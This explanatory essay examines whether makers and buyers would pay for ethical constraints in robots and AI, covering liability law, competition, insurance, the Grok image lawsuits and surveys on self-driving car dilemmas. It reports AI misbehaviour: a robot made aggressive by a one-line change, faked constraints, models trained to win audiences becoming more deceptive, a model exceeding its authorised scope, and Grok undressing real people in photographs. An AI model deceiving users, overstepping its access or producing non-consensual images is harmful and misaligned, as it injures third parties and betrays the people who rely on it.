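# Would anyone buy an ethical robot? The incentives of makers, consumers and militaries

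## What an ethical robot is and who has a say in whether it is sold

An ethical robot takes moral considerations into account when it acts, so it will sometimes refuse to do what its owner wants. It has an ethical constraint, which is a limit, built into a machine or attached to its sale, that stops some uses on moral grounds even when the owner wants them. For example, a man whose vegetables are shaded by his neighbour's pear tree might tell his household robot to pour weedkiller along the fence, where the tree's roots run. A purely useful robot, which does whatever its owner asks within its abilities, would pour it, but a robot with an ethical constraint would refuse. Whether the man would have bought the robot had he known this, and whether any company would make it if he would not, are questions about incentives as much as about ethics.

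### Safe, lawful, obedient, ethical

An ethical robot weighs how its actions affect people, and holds back or steps in because of those effects. People often confuse this with other qualities they might want in a machine. A safe robot does not hurt anyone through malfunction or clumsiness, a lawful robot stays within the law, and an obedient robot does what its owner tells it.

The robot with the weedkiller is obedient, and it may be safe, since no drop touches anybody's skin, but it breaks the law by destroying someone else's property. The owner could instead tell it to dig a trench on his own side of the fence and cut every root it finds there. That order is safe to carry out and, in many places, lawful, but it is still a rotten thing to do to a neighbour, whose tree may well die.

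A robot can be safe without being either obedient or ethical. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a set of replies by eight machine ethicists and commentators, Fabio Fossa imagines a gravely ill woman of sound mind whose robot carer feeds her without ever hurting her. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot keeps feeding her. In the same collection, Susan and Michael Anderson describe a robot that is right to do some harm when it pushes a small child over to keep him from running in front of a car. Law and ethics can also conflict, as in a case from van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. A woman who has been drinking at home tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser wired to the ignition, which enforces a sensible law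 by keeping the car from starting and so leaves her with her attacker.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The usual classification of ethical robots comes from the philosopher James Moor's 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His weakest category is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys also qualify because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

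Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near. The engineers thought about honesty and the value of life when they designed these machines, but the machines themselves contain no representation of either.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes such machines as acting *from* ethics, not merely according to it. His example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. The ethical governor that Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots is an attempt at a narrow explicit agent. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the standard example, also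 have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor thought the first two kinds were already familiar in daily life, and they are still the kinds that shops sell. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) classes most current AI applications, from self-driving cars to content filters, as implicit agents. Czyszczoń regards explicit agents as largely a research programme and full agents as speculation. In 2019 the roboticist Alan Winfield, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, knew of only a handful of explicit agents, all laboratory prototypes.

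AI assistants that decline a request and give a moral reason are harder to classify. In *Making Moral Machines* (2020), Formosa and Ryan treat a neural network as potentially an explicit agent if it is trained on ethical data and can adjust its behaviour to new situations. Some assistants now on sale may meet that test. A stricter test would require that the moral reason an assistant gives is what caused the refusal, which is much harder to establish.

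Philosophers argue about the explicit kind, usually called an artificial moral agent, which is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. Hardly anyone objects to implicit agents, and *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018) recommends that engineers design every robot as one. The distinction matters less to a customer, whose vegetable patch stays shaded whether the robot refuses because using weedkiller near a fence is on a list or because it reasoned its way to the same refusal.

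### Where the limit sits and who can remove it

If a robot's maker does not want to help kill pear trees, its engineers can program or train the robot to refuse the order, whoever gives it. The maker can later remove this limit with a software update. The owner cannot remove it unless he or somebody else breaks into the software, which may be easy. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so there was a single point to attack.

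The maker can instead write the limit into the contract, in what software suppliers call a usage policy. The robot will then still poison the tree if asked. The maker can cancel the service or sue, but only if it finds out. Maker and buyer can agree to drop the term at any time, and a large enough customer can make its removal a condition of the sale.

The maker can also leave the choice to the operator, the person or business that runs the robot day to day. A care home's robots, for example, might have a setting for whether they serve alcohol. The manager can quickly change it within the range the maker allows, and the residents have to accept the manager's choice.

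Formosa and Ryan note the open question of whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings, and they treat it as a question about how to build such machines, not whether to build them. The answer largely determines how well the neighbour is protected. A limit that the owner can switch off barely restricts him, and it protects her mainly from owners who would have left it on. Legislators also have a say, because if they make the limit compulsory, maker and buyer can no longer agree to leave it out.

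### Maker, buyer, user and third party

In the garden, the buyer and the user are the same man. The neighbour is a third party, someone affected by a machine who does not make, buy or use it. But the buyer and user are often different people, and then it matters a good deal whom a constraint protects. In another case from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If a daughter bought the robot to look after her father's health, she may want it to refuse.

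The philosopher Erica Neely, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, argues that whether the robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. Someone who has agreed to a care robot has accepted a little paternalism in advance, so the robot should probably refuse, though Neely adds that patients keep a right to decline treatment and that in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm. A utility robot is more like an extendable grabber for reaching high shelves, and should fetch the glass. In all these variants, refusing protects the buyer or someone the buyer has in mind. The robot in the pear tree case would be harder to sell, because its refusal protects the tree's owner, who pays nothing towards the robot.

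Economists call this kind of harm or benefit an externality because it falls on third parties and so isn't included in the price. Suppose the man values the extra sun at £100 and the neighbour values her tree at £500. Killing the tree leaves them £400 worse off in total, but this loss does not affect the robot's price.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a feature. An owner who cares only about his vegetables has a negative willingness to pay for the refusal, because he would want £100 off a robot that came with it. An owner who would be ashamed to look at the stump might pay extra for a robot that refuses.

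Evidence of how many owners there are of each sort can come from stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, or revealed preferences, which are what they actually buy and use. One participant quoted in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, a 2025 study, said that a robot must have some morality to stop people from using it to harm others, and then wondered what right and wrong are. This stated preference is weaker evidence than a purchase would be, because the participant didn't have to spend any money to express it.

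### The dispute over selling moral machines

Philosophers have also argued about whether companies should be allowed to sell artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building them, found none convincing, and called for a moratorium on commercialising robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Researchers could keep studying the questions in the meantime.

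Much of their case is that makers who promise morality are really promising safety. Lift doors have sensors and lawn mowers have guards, and nobody proposes to give either moral reasoning. They think calling a product moral encourages the buyer to believe that it cares about him. That might make the product more desirable and so more profitable, but it would deceive the buyer.

Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. First, a robot that is merely safe avoids knocking people into a river but won't rescue someone who is drowning. Second, one person's safety can compete with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone. Third, safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient decides against taking his pills. They want machines that can weigh these considerations when no human can decide in time or when handing the decision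 to a human would be inappropriate. A toaster never faces such decisions, so it doesn't need this ability. The reply succeeds against the claim that safe machines are always enough, but it is less effective in the pear tree case, where the problem is that the owner wants the harm done.

Machine ethicists are much less united on misuse by owners. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins start from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. They object that a robot which judges its owner's requests restricts his autonomy, often in situations where the right answer is unclear. Their examples of unclear cases include a car breathalyser that stops a woman from driving and a request for a fourth glass of wine. Neely partly agrees. She calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, since anybody can drop a heavy object out of a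 window and nobody responds by making all objects light. Adam Poulsen would never make a breathalyser a moral agent. The Andersons would have a care robot ring the doctor if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking. Formosa and Ryan point out that an ordinary ignition lock strands the woman whatever her reasons for driving, so it is odd to treat its inability to consider them as an advantage.

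A robot that can refuse will sometimes refuse wrongly in hard cases. That does not make every refusal doubtful, because some cases, such as the burglary and the weedkiller, are not hard.

Machine ethicists also argued that moral machines are inevitable as robots move into hospitals, homes and war. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give Corti as a counterexample. This software listens to emergency calls and flags possible heart attacks, but a human operator makes the decisions. Fossa accepts the example but denies that it generalises, because Corti only supports a person who is doing the job. If a machine did the whole job, he says, its makers could have it stop whenever a moral question came up, but this would make it less appealing to customers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins expect the word "moral" to help sell robots, though neither they nor Fossa offer sales figures.

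The other argument was that morals would make the public trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to justify building moral machines on the grounds that robots are unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan concede that morals could either raise or lower trust. People trust a tool because they can predict it, and a moral machine is harder to predict. But they might trust a moral machine the way they trust a friend, because they understand its reasons. Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would lead to trust at all, and says nobody will know without field trials.

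Winfield thought the moratorium premature in 2019, since commercial development of explicit agents had not begun. He is not enthusiastic about selling them, and if they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, also does not object to the research but wants the economic use held back. One of his worries is that if people could buy a replica of their own moral stances to make them more "morally efficient", those who could not afford one would fall behind.

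There is also a presumptive case for allowing the sale, however good or bad the machines are. People may ordinarily make and buy what they like, so those who want a ban must give a sufficient reason for it. Banning the machines to protect customers who know what they are buying is paternalism, which needs its own defence. If makers mislead customers about what "moral" means, governments can forbid the misleading label and leave the machine on the market. If the breathalyser example justified a ban, it would also justify banning existing ignition locks, which could strand the same woman, yet hardly anyone thinks those should be illegal.

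This presumption is weakest where third parties are concerned, since a ban that protected the neighbour would not be paternalistic towards the owner. But a moratorium on moral robots does not protect her, because it leaves on sale the purely useful robot, which pours the weedkiller. A defender of the moratorium can answer that the owner is to blame and that she can sue him. That may be enough for the weedkiller, but it does not help her with the trench, because in many places he had a legal right to dig it.

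## When an ethical constraint raises or lowers the maker's profit

The neighbour has no legal claim over the trench, but she would keep her tree if the robot refused to dig. A company would have to build in that refusal, and its managers will want to know how it would affect their profit.

### The calculation

Suppose a company sells N robots and earns a margin of m on each, after allowing for any damages it expects to pay. Its profit is Nm. It then adds an ethical constraint. A share r of its buyers leave because they want a robot that does what it is told, and some new buyers, equal to a share g of the old sales, arrive because they like the constraint. Each robot costs c more to make and sells for p more. The company also avoids some expected liability, l, on each robot. For example, if the constraint removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of paying $50,000 in damages, l is $25. The change in profit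 is:

N(1 − r + g)(m − c + p + l) − Nm

In an invented case, a company sells 100,000 robots at a margin of $500 each and makes $50m. It then adds an ethical constraint that costs $20 per robot but avoids $25 of liability, which raises the margin to $505. Nobody will pay extra for the constraint, and the company loses 3% of its buyers and gains 1%. Sales fall to 98,000 robots, and profit falls by $510,000 to $49.49m.

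The constraint more than covers its own cost, since the company spends $20 to avoid $25. The company still loses money because it sells 2,000 fewer robots. To break even it would have to avoid $30.20 of liability per robot, $20 for the cost of the constraint and $10.20 for the lost sales. In general, the constraint raises profit when:

p + l − c > m(r − g) / (1 − r + g)

The extra profit per robot needed to make up for lost sales grows with the margin. A company that earned $2,000 on each robot would need an extra $40.82 per robot, not $10.20, to make up for losing the same 2% of its sales. Software companies often keep most of what a customer pays, so they lose a lot when a refusal drives one away.

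Small changes in price or demand can determine whether the constraint increases profit. The company in the example would profit from the constraint if buyers paid $5.21 more for it, or if it attracted slightly over 2% new buyers instead of 1%. Nobody can forecast sales of a new kind of robot that precisely, so two managers with the same information could reasonably disagree about whether the constraint would increase profit.

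Suppose that each robot with the constraint spares third parties $80 of harm. The 98,000 robots would spare them $7.84m in total, but the company still leaves the constraint out because adding it would cost the company $510,000. The company bears only $25 of each $80 of harm, because some victims never find out which robot harmed them, some cannot afford to sue, and some, like the neighbour with the trench, have no claim. The other $55 is an externality.

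In theory, the potential victims could together pay the company $600,000 to add the constraint and be much better off. But they are strangers who don't yet know that a robot will harm them, so they are unlikely to do so.

Even a constraint that protects nobody will make money if it is cheap and buyers like the sound of it, so profit can also make a useless constraint look effective.

### Constraints that buyers cannot check

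A buyer can tell a robot to spray weedkiller and see whether it refuses, but he cannot easily find out what it would do in a rare emergency, or whether its advice quietly favours the company that made it. Economists use the term "credence quality" for a property that the buyer cannot check even after using the product, and much of what people would want from an ethical robot fits that description.

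*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment in which changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot competitive or aggressive. The experiment used two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a human and the other for an assistant. The human had to go to one of two buttons, and only the assistant had information on which button carried a reward and which a penalty. The assistant predicted where the human was heading and simulated the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It scored each result and took the action with the best score.

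The three versions of the assistant all needed the same ability to predict what the human would do, but they were scored differently. The version scored on how well the human did waved her away from the wrong button. The version scored on its own reward went for the right button itself and sometimes blocked her path. The version that counted the human's losses as good pointed her to the wrong button.

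They warn that an unscrupulous manufacturer could build subtler versions of this behaviour into its robots to exploit naive or vulnerable users or gain a market advantage. They compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during the test. They know of no technical remedy. They think the fear of exposure is a significant disincentive, and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would also encourage manufacturers to act ethically.

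In the invented case, a company could earn more by advertising the constraint and leaving it out. Suppose the 3% of buyers leave because the robot is slower when it stops to check the effects of its actions. They notice the delay, but nobody can see the checking. The dishonest company keeps those buyers, attracts the 1% who like the advertisement, and saves the $20. It sells 101,000 robots at a margin of $500 and makes $50.5m, about $1m more than the honest company.

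The cheating maker earns $500,000 more than it would by selling a purely useful robot labelled as such. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the fraud loses money on average only if getting caught costs more than $10m. A scandal can easily cost a large company that much. But this fraud would be much harder to detect than Volkswagen's, because researchers could measure exhaust on the road but can't easily measure what a robot would do in an emergency that hasn't happened yet.

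Cheats also hurt honest makers. A buyer who would pay $50 extra for a robot that spares his neighbours has no reason to do so if he can't tell it from a fake, so the premium p stays at zero even when people care. An independent certifier could check the robot for him, if he trusts the certifier.

### Rivals who leave the constraint out

The share of buyers a company loses depends on what else they can buy. Take two companies that each sell 100,000 purely useful robots, with the same costs as in the invented case. If only one adds the constraint, its 2,000 lost customers go to the other. Each company's profit then depends on both decisions:

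| | The other company adds the constraint | The other company leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| This company adds it | $50.50m | $49.49m |
| This company leaves it out | $51.00m | $50.00m |

Whatever the other company does, each one earns more by leaving the constraint out. But each would earn $500,000 more if both added it than if neither did, because they would avoid the liability without losing customers to each other. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. The companies could promise each other to add the constraint, but each would gain another $500,000 by quietly breaking the promise.

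A company in this position might sincerely ask for a law requiring a constraint it won't add voluntarily, but only if the constraint saves more in liability than it costs. If the constraint cost $40 per robot instead of $20, both companies would lose money under the law and probably lobby against it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competing for an audience changes language models. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by a third language model, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama to write more like the winning pitches and, in a second version of the training, to predict the customers' comments as well. They repeated the experiment with election messages for political candidates and with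 social media posts about news stories.

The researchers then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on new material, and used another model to check the texts for false claims and other harmful content. They had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. After training with comments, Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests after the same training, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

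The study's best-known figures make the trade-off between success and honesty look more consistent than it was. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures in the same summary come from different models. Deception and success also did not always rise together. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% of posts even though its posts became more popular. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half under one method, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the model gained almost no extra customers.

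The experiment gives good evidence that training a model only to win an audience tends to make it less honest, but weaker evidence that the dishonesty is what wins the audience over. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they did not establish whether the false claims were the reason.

The simulated customers also never received the goods, so they couldn't return the case that wasn't silicone, leave a bad review or sue. In the formula's terms, El and Zou rewarded the models for sales and set liability to zero. A real company is in roughly the same position if its customers can't check its claims and its victims can't sue it.

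AI companies have had to consider their rivals when deciding how fast to build models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

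OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product it could have sold. But customers would have disliked this fault too, since a business that gives a model access to one of its databases does not want it getting into another. OpenAI may have been protecting outsiders, its customers or itself, and any of these motives would have led to the same decision.

Anthropic's decision is clearer evidence about competition than about conduct. The company made its willingness to pause depend on how close its rivals were, which is the reasoning in the right-hand column of the table. Its conduct is harder to infer, because a company can withdraw a promise to pause and still pause later.

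### Casey's bad man

The law can make it expensive to leave the constraint out. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) argues that this matters far more than anything moral philosophers tell engineers. Casey draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would. Such a man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Casey expects profit-maximising companies to build robots like him, which will "not maximize morality, but minimize liability".

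In his main example, five teenagers chasing a ball suddenly run in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. In a place with strict liability, the company pays for every injury its car causes, whoever is at fault. If each injury costs $1m, swerving costs the company $1m and driving on costs it $5m, so it programs the car to swerve. In a place that recognises contributory negligence as a defence, the company owes nothing to people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident. Because the teenagers ran into the road, driving on now costs the company nothing, while swerving still costs $1m. The company therefore programs the car to hit all five, even though the crash is morally the same in both places.

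Casey finds the same reasoning in decisions that nobody notices. Tesla's driver assistance system, for example, keeps close to the speed limit. A slightly lower speed would make journeys longer but save some lives across millions of them. Still, people assume that Tesla's engineers looked up the legal speed for each road, and don't expect them to calculate the morally best one.

He also compares these robots with a test for carelessness that another American judge, Learned Hand, wrote as a formula. Under it, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss it would cause. Hand counted everyone's losses, whereas the bad man counts only what he will have to pay. The constraint in the invented case costs $20 and prevents $80 of harm, so a company that left it out would be negligent by Hand's test. The company still leaves it out because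 it expects that most of its victims will never reach court.

Casey finds this hopeful, because if a company responds only to the law, citizens can make its robots behave well by changing the law, without having to agree with the company about ethics. The invented case supports him. If the company had to pay for all $80 of harm, it would owe another $55 on every purely useful robot, and its profit from selling them would fall from $50.0m to $44.5m. A company with the constraint would still make $49.49m, since its robots no longer do that harm. The better law favors the ethical robot only by making the purely useful one less profitable.

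One weak point in Casey's argument is that buyers affect a maker's profit as well as judges. Casey mentions consumer psychology and bad publicity in a footnote, and says that accounting for them would make robots' behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical. He may be right about cars, because buyers tend to prefer a car that protects the people inside it, and that preference could outweigh the damages for the five teenagers. But some buyers of other products may care about third parties and be willing to pay to protect them. Casey doesn't examine any evidence on whether there are enough of these buyers.

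Liability law is also limited because it can only put a price on harm that the law recognises. If a man dug the trench with a spade, the neighbour would have no claim against him. To make the robot's maker pay for her tree, legislators would first have to give her such a claim, and they may have good reasons not to, since people also have an interest in digging their own gardens.

### Liability for defective software

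The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products do, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. A correction published on 7 May 2026 moved the start a day earlier, and some law firm summaries, including Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), still give it as after 9 December.

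Member states also have to write the directive into their own law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The new rules should raise a maker's expected liability. Anyone the robot injures can claim, even someone such as the neighbour who never bought it. If a claimant's case is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and if the maker does not, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the robot was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage.

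The maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her, so a usage policy that forbids poisoning trees would not be enough to protect it. The court can, however, consider the instructions when it decides whether the robot was defective. The maker also cannot remove the constraint in a later update and then argue that the defect arose after the sale. It is responsible for its own updates, and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe.

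But the neighbour still has to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect. A spade is not defective just because someone can dig up a tree with it, but her lawyer could argue that a spade can't understand an order and that the maker could foresee this one, since courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. Judges have not settled whether obeying a bad order can be a defect. She also can't win just by pointing to a better robot, because under the directive a better product on the market does not by itself make another one defective. A company can therefore leave the constraint out even after a rival has shown that it works.

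The directive covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so if the pear tree stood in a commercial orchard, its owner would have no claim under these rules.

A milder version of the rule in Casey's second jurisdiction also still exists, under which a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault. If a court cut the teenagers' damages by more than 80%, the company would again pay less for hitting all five than for injuring the passenger.

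Liability law may also discourage companies from advertising a robot as ethical. In judging what people may expect of a product, courts consider how the maker presents it and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. A company that advertises a robot as ethical may therefore owe more when the robot fails than a company that promised nothing. Lawyers might advise a company to build in the constraint without mentioning it. But then the constraint can't attract new buyers or justify a higher price, which are two of the three ways it might have paid for itself.

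Legislators are still arguing about how much further to go. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with an Italian member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members were split in October over whether to bring such rules back. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

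### Insurance

If a maker insures itself against liability, the saving from a constraint depends on the premium. If the insurer charges the same for every robot, the maker saves nothing by adding the constraint. If it charges less for robots that harm fewer people, the maker gets some of the saving back. To set premiums that way, the insurer has to tell a real constraint from a fake, which the buyer could not do. The insurer has more money and expertise than the buyer, but few past claims to learn from.

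Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes a rich company more careful, because it must now pay for the damage itself, but has much less effect on a company with few assets. A start-up with $5m in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100m of damage imposes an expected loss of $1m on others, but its own expected loss is only $50,000, since it cannot lose more than it has. Without insurance, its victims may get very little.

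Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI a direct claim against the liability insurer. The decree also creates a presumption that the AI caused the harm, which the defendant can rebut. The direct claim may be worth little if the insurance policy excludes AI.

### What Grok's images cost

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, on 23 November 2026. According to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), Virginia alleges that xAI was behind its rivals in 2025, that Musk pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok's image generator, and that the company launched a "spicy mode"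 designed to produce nudity. It cites an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eleven days, of which about 23,000 depicted children.

The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's lawyers as saying "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, xAI tried to win customers by leaving out a limit that its rivals kept, as the table of two companies predicts.

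The cost of building a constraint can hardly have been the reason. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Thirty more engineers at, say, $500,000 each would have cost about 18 cents per user per year. For software on this scale, c is close to zero, so the decision depends on how many customers the company expects a constraint to win or lose.

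Some customers were evidently willing to pay for a product without an ethical constraint. After the public outcry in January, X restricted image editing on the network to paying subscribers, and according to Virginia its revenue from purchases in the mobile app rose by 18% in a single day. One day's sales do not show that the strategy was profitable over the year, and the figure comes from the company's opponents in court. The people in the photographs were third parties, and any subscriber could still edit their images.

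The penalties are much harder to estimate, and a maker that cared only about profit could not have learned much about their likely size from its lawyers in 2025. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, as well as compensation for consumers and the profits the company made from the conduct. If a court counted 1,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5m. If it counted each of the 986,624 downloads of the Grok app to devices in Virginia, the maximum would be almost $2.5bn.

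He could have learned more from how slowly regulators move. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law. The European Commission was also still investigating in December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create, but Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. A profit-maximising company will give less weight to a fine that comes years later, if at all, than to subscriptions it sells today.

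Regulators got some changes without imposing a fine. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that by October the company had stopped British users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornography. But Virginia state investigators say that shortly before the lawsuit, Grok was still turning ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking whether those people had consented.

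An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best approach when regulators have not vigorously enforced the rules they already had. Weak enforcement would also reduce the incentive to comply for a maker who reasons like Casey's "bad man", because he counts a ban as a cost only to the extent that he expects to be penalized for breaking it.

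## What car buyers approve of and what they would buy

Casey's company considered only what each crash would cost it in court. Its customers might care about their own survival, because any of them could be the passenger. A car that swerves to spare five teenagers has an extreme ethical constraint, since it protects other people by sacrificing the buyer's life.

The best-known evidence on whether people would buy such a car comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total, run between June and November 2015. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and each received 25 cents.

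### Six surveys

The respondents read about self-driving cars that could not avoid killing someone. In the main scenario, a car must either drive on and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. A minimising car does whatever kills fewer people, while a self-protective car always saves its passengers.

In the first study, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median rating of how cars should behave was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). Their median prediction of how cars would actually behave was 70.

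The second study varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% of its 451 respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved, reaching about the same level as in the first study.

The third study was the first to ask about buying. Its 259 respondents imagined riding alone, with a colleague or with a relative. Even with a relative in the car, they rated the sacrifice slightly on the moral side of the scale. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each car from 1 to 100, the median for a minimising car that would kill them and their relative was 19. The median for the self-protective car was 50, only about the middle of the scale.

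In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways a car might behave. They did this three times, to rate how moral each was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars behaving that way, and how likely they would be to buy such a car. The car that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. This is the clearest result of the six studies because the same people gave all three ratings.

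The last two studies were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people considered a driver or a car that could sacrifice itself to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice about equally moral whether the driver or the car made it, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law enforce it on cars than on human drivers, but average support for enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every version.

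The sixth study asked 393 people how likely they would be to consider buying a self-driving car with and without a regulation requiring it to minimise casualties. The median rating was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. These ratings don't show how much sales would fall. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that opinion might change, because they measured it when the issue was very new to the public.

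The respondents could have held all these views consistently and without hypocrisy. Many people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, yet wouldn't give one themselves and would be horrified by a law requiring it. Similarly, a respondent who calls the sacrifice moral may mean that it is admirable rather than required of every passenger.

### Why each buyer chooses self-protection

Buyers can have a selfish reason to want everyone to drive a minimising car and still not buy one. Suppose Ann and Ben live on the same street, each in a household of five, and each drives alone past the other's house on the way to work. Over the life of each car, there is a one in a million chance that the other household will be in the road, too close for the car to stop. A minimising car would then swerve and kill its driver, while a self-protective car would kill all five pedestrians.

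The table shows the expected deaths in Ann's household, per million such cases. Ben's table is the same with the names exchanged.

| | Ben buys a minimising car | Ben buys a self-protective car |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys a minimising car | 1 | 6 |
| Ann buys a self-protective car | 0 | 5 |

Buying the self-protective car reduces expected deaths in Ann's household by one, whatever Ben does. Ben reasons the same way, so both buy it and end up with five expected deaths per household when they could have had one. The two robot companies face the same social dilemma.

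If a car carries p people and threatens k pedestrians, each household expects p deaths when both cars minimise deaths and k when both protect their passengers. Everyone therefore gains from the minimising rule when k is greater than p. With one passenger and one pedestrian, nobody gains, which fits the 23% approval in the second study.

Ann and Ben could make a deal and check each other's car settings, but millions of strangers cannot, so Ann would have to rely on a law. Without a law or a change in social norms, manufacturers will probably find the self-protective car easier to sell, as Shariff told CNN in June 2016.

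### Why a mandate could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues feared that such a law would save some pedestrians but lead to more deaths overall by delaying the switch to self-driving cars. They cite an estimate that these cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. A driver who dislikes the mandated car and keeps driving herself remains a danger to everyone, including the pedestrians the law was meant to protect.

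A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths than it prevents, even if it deterred very few drivers from switching to them. Suppose that human drivers in an imaginary country cause 40,000 deaths a year, and that a full switch to self-driving cars would cut that to 4,000. The law would save another 80 people a year, because crashes that force a choice between lives are rare. But each 1% of drivers who refused to switch because of the law would lead to 360 more deaths a year, so it would do more harm than good if it deterred more than about 1 driver in 450.

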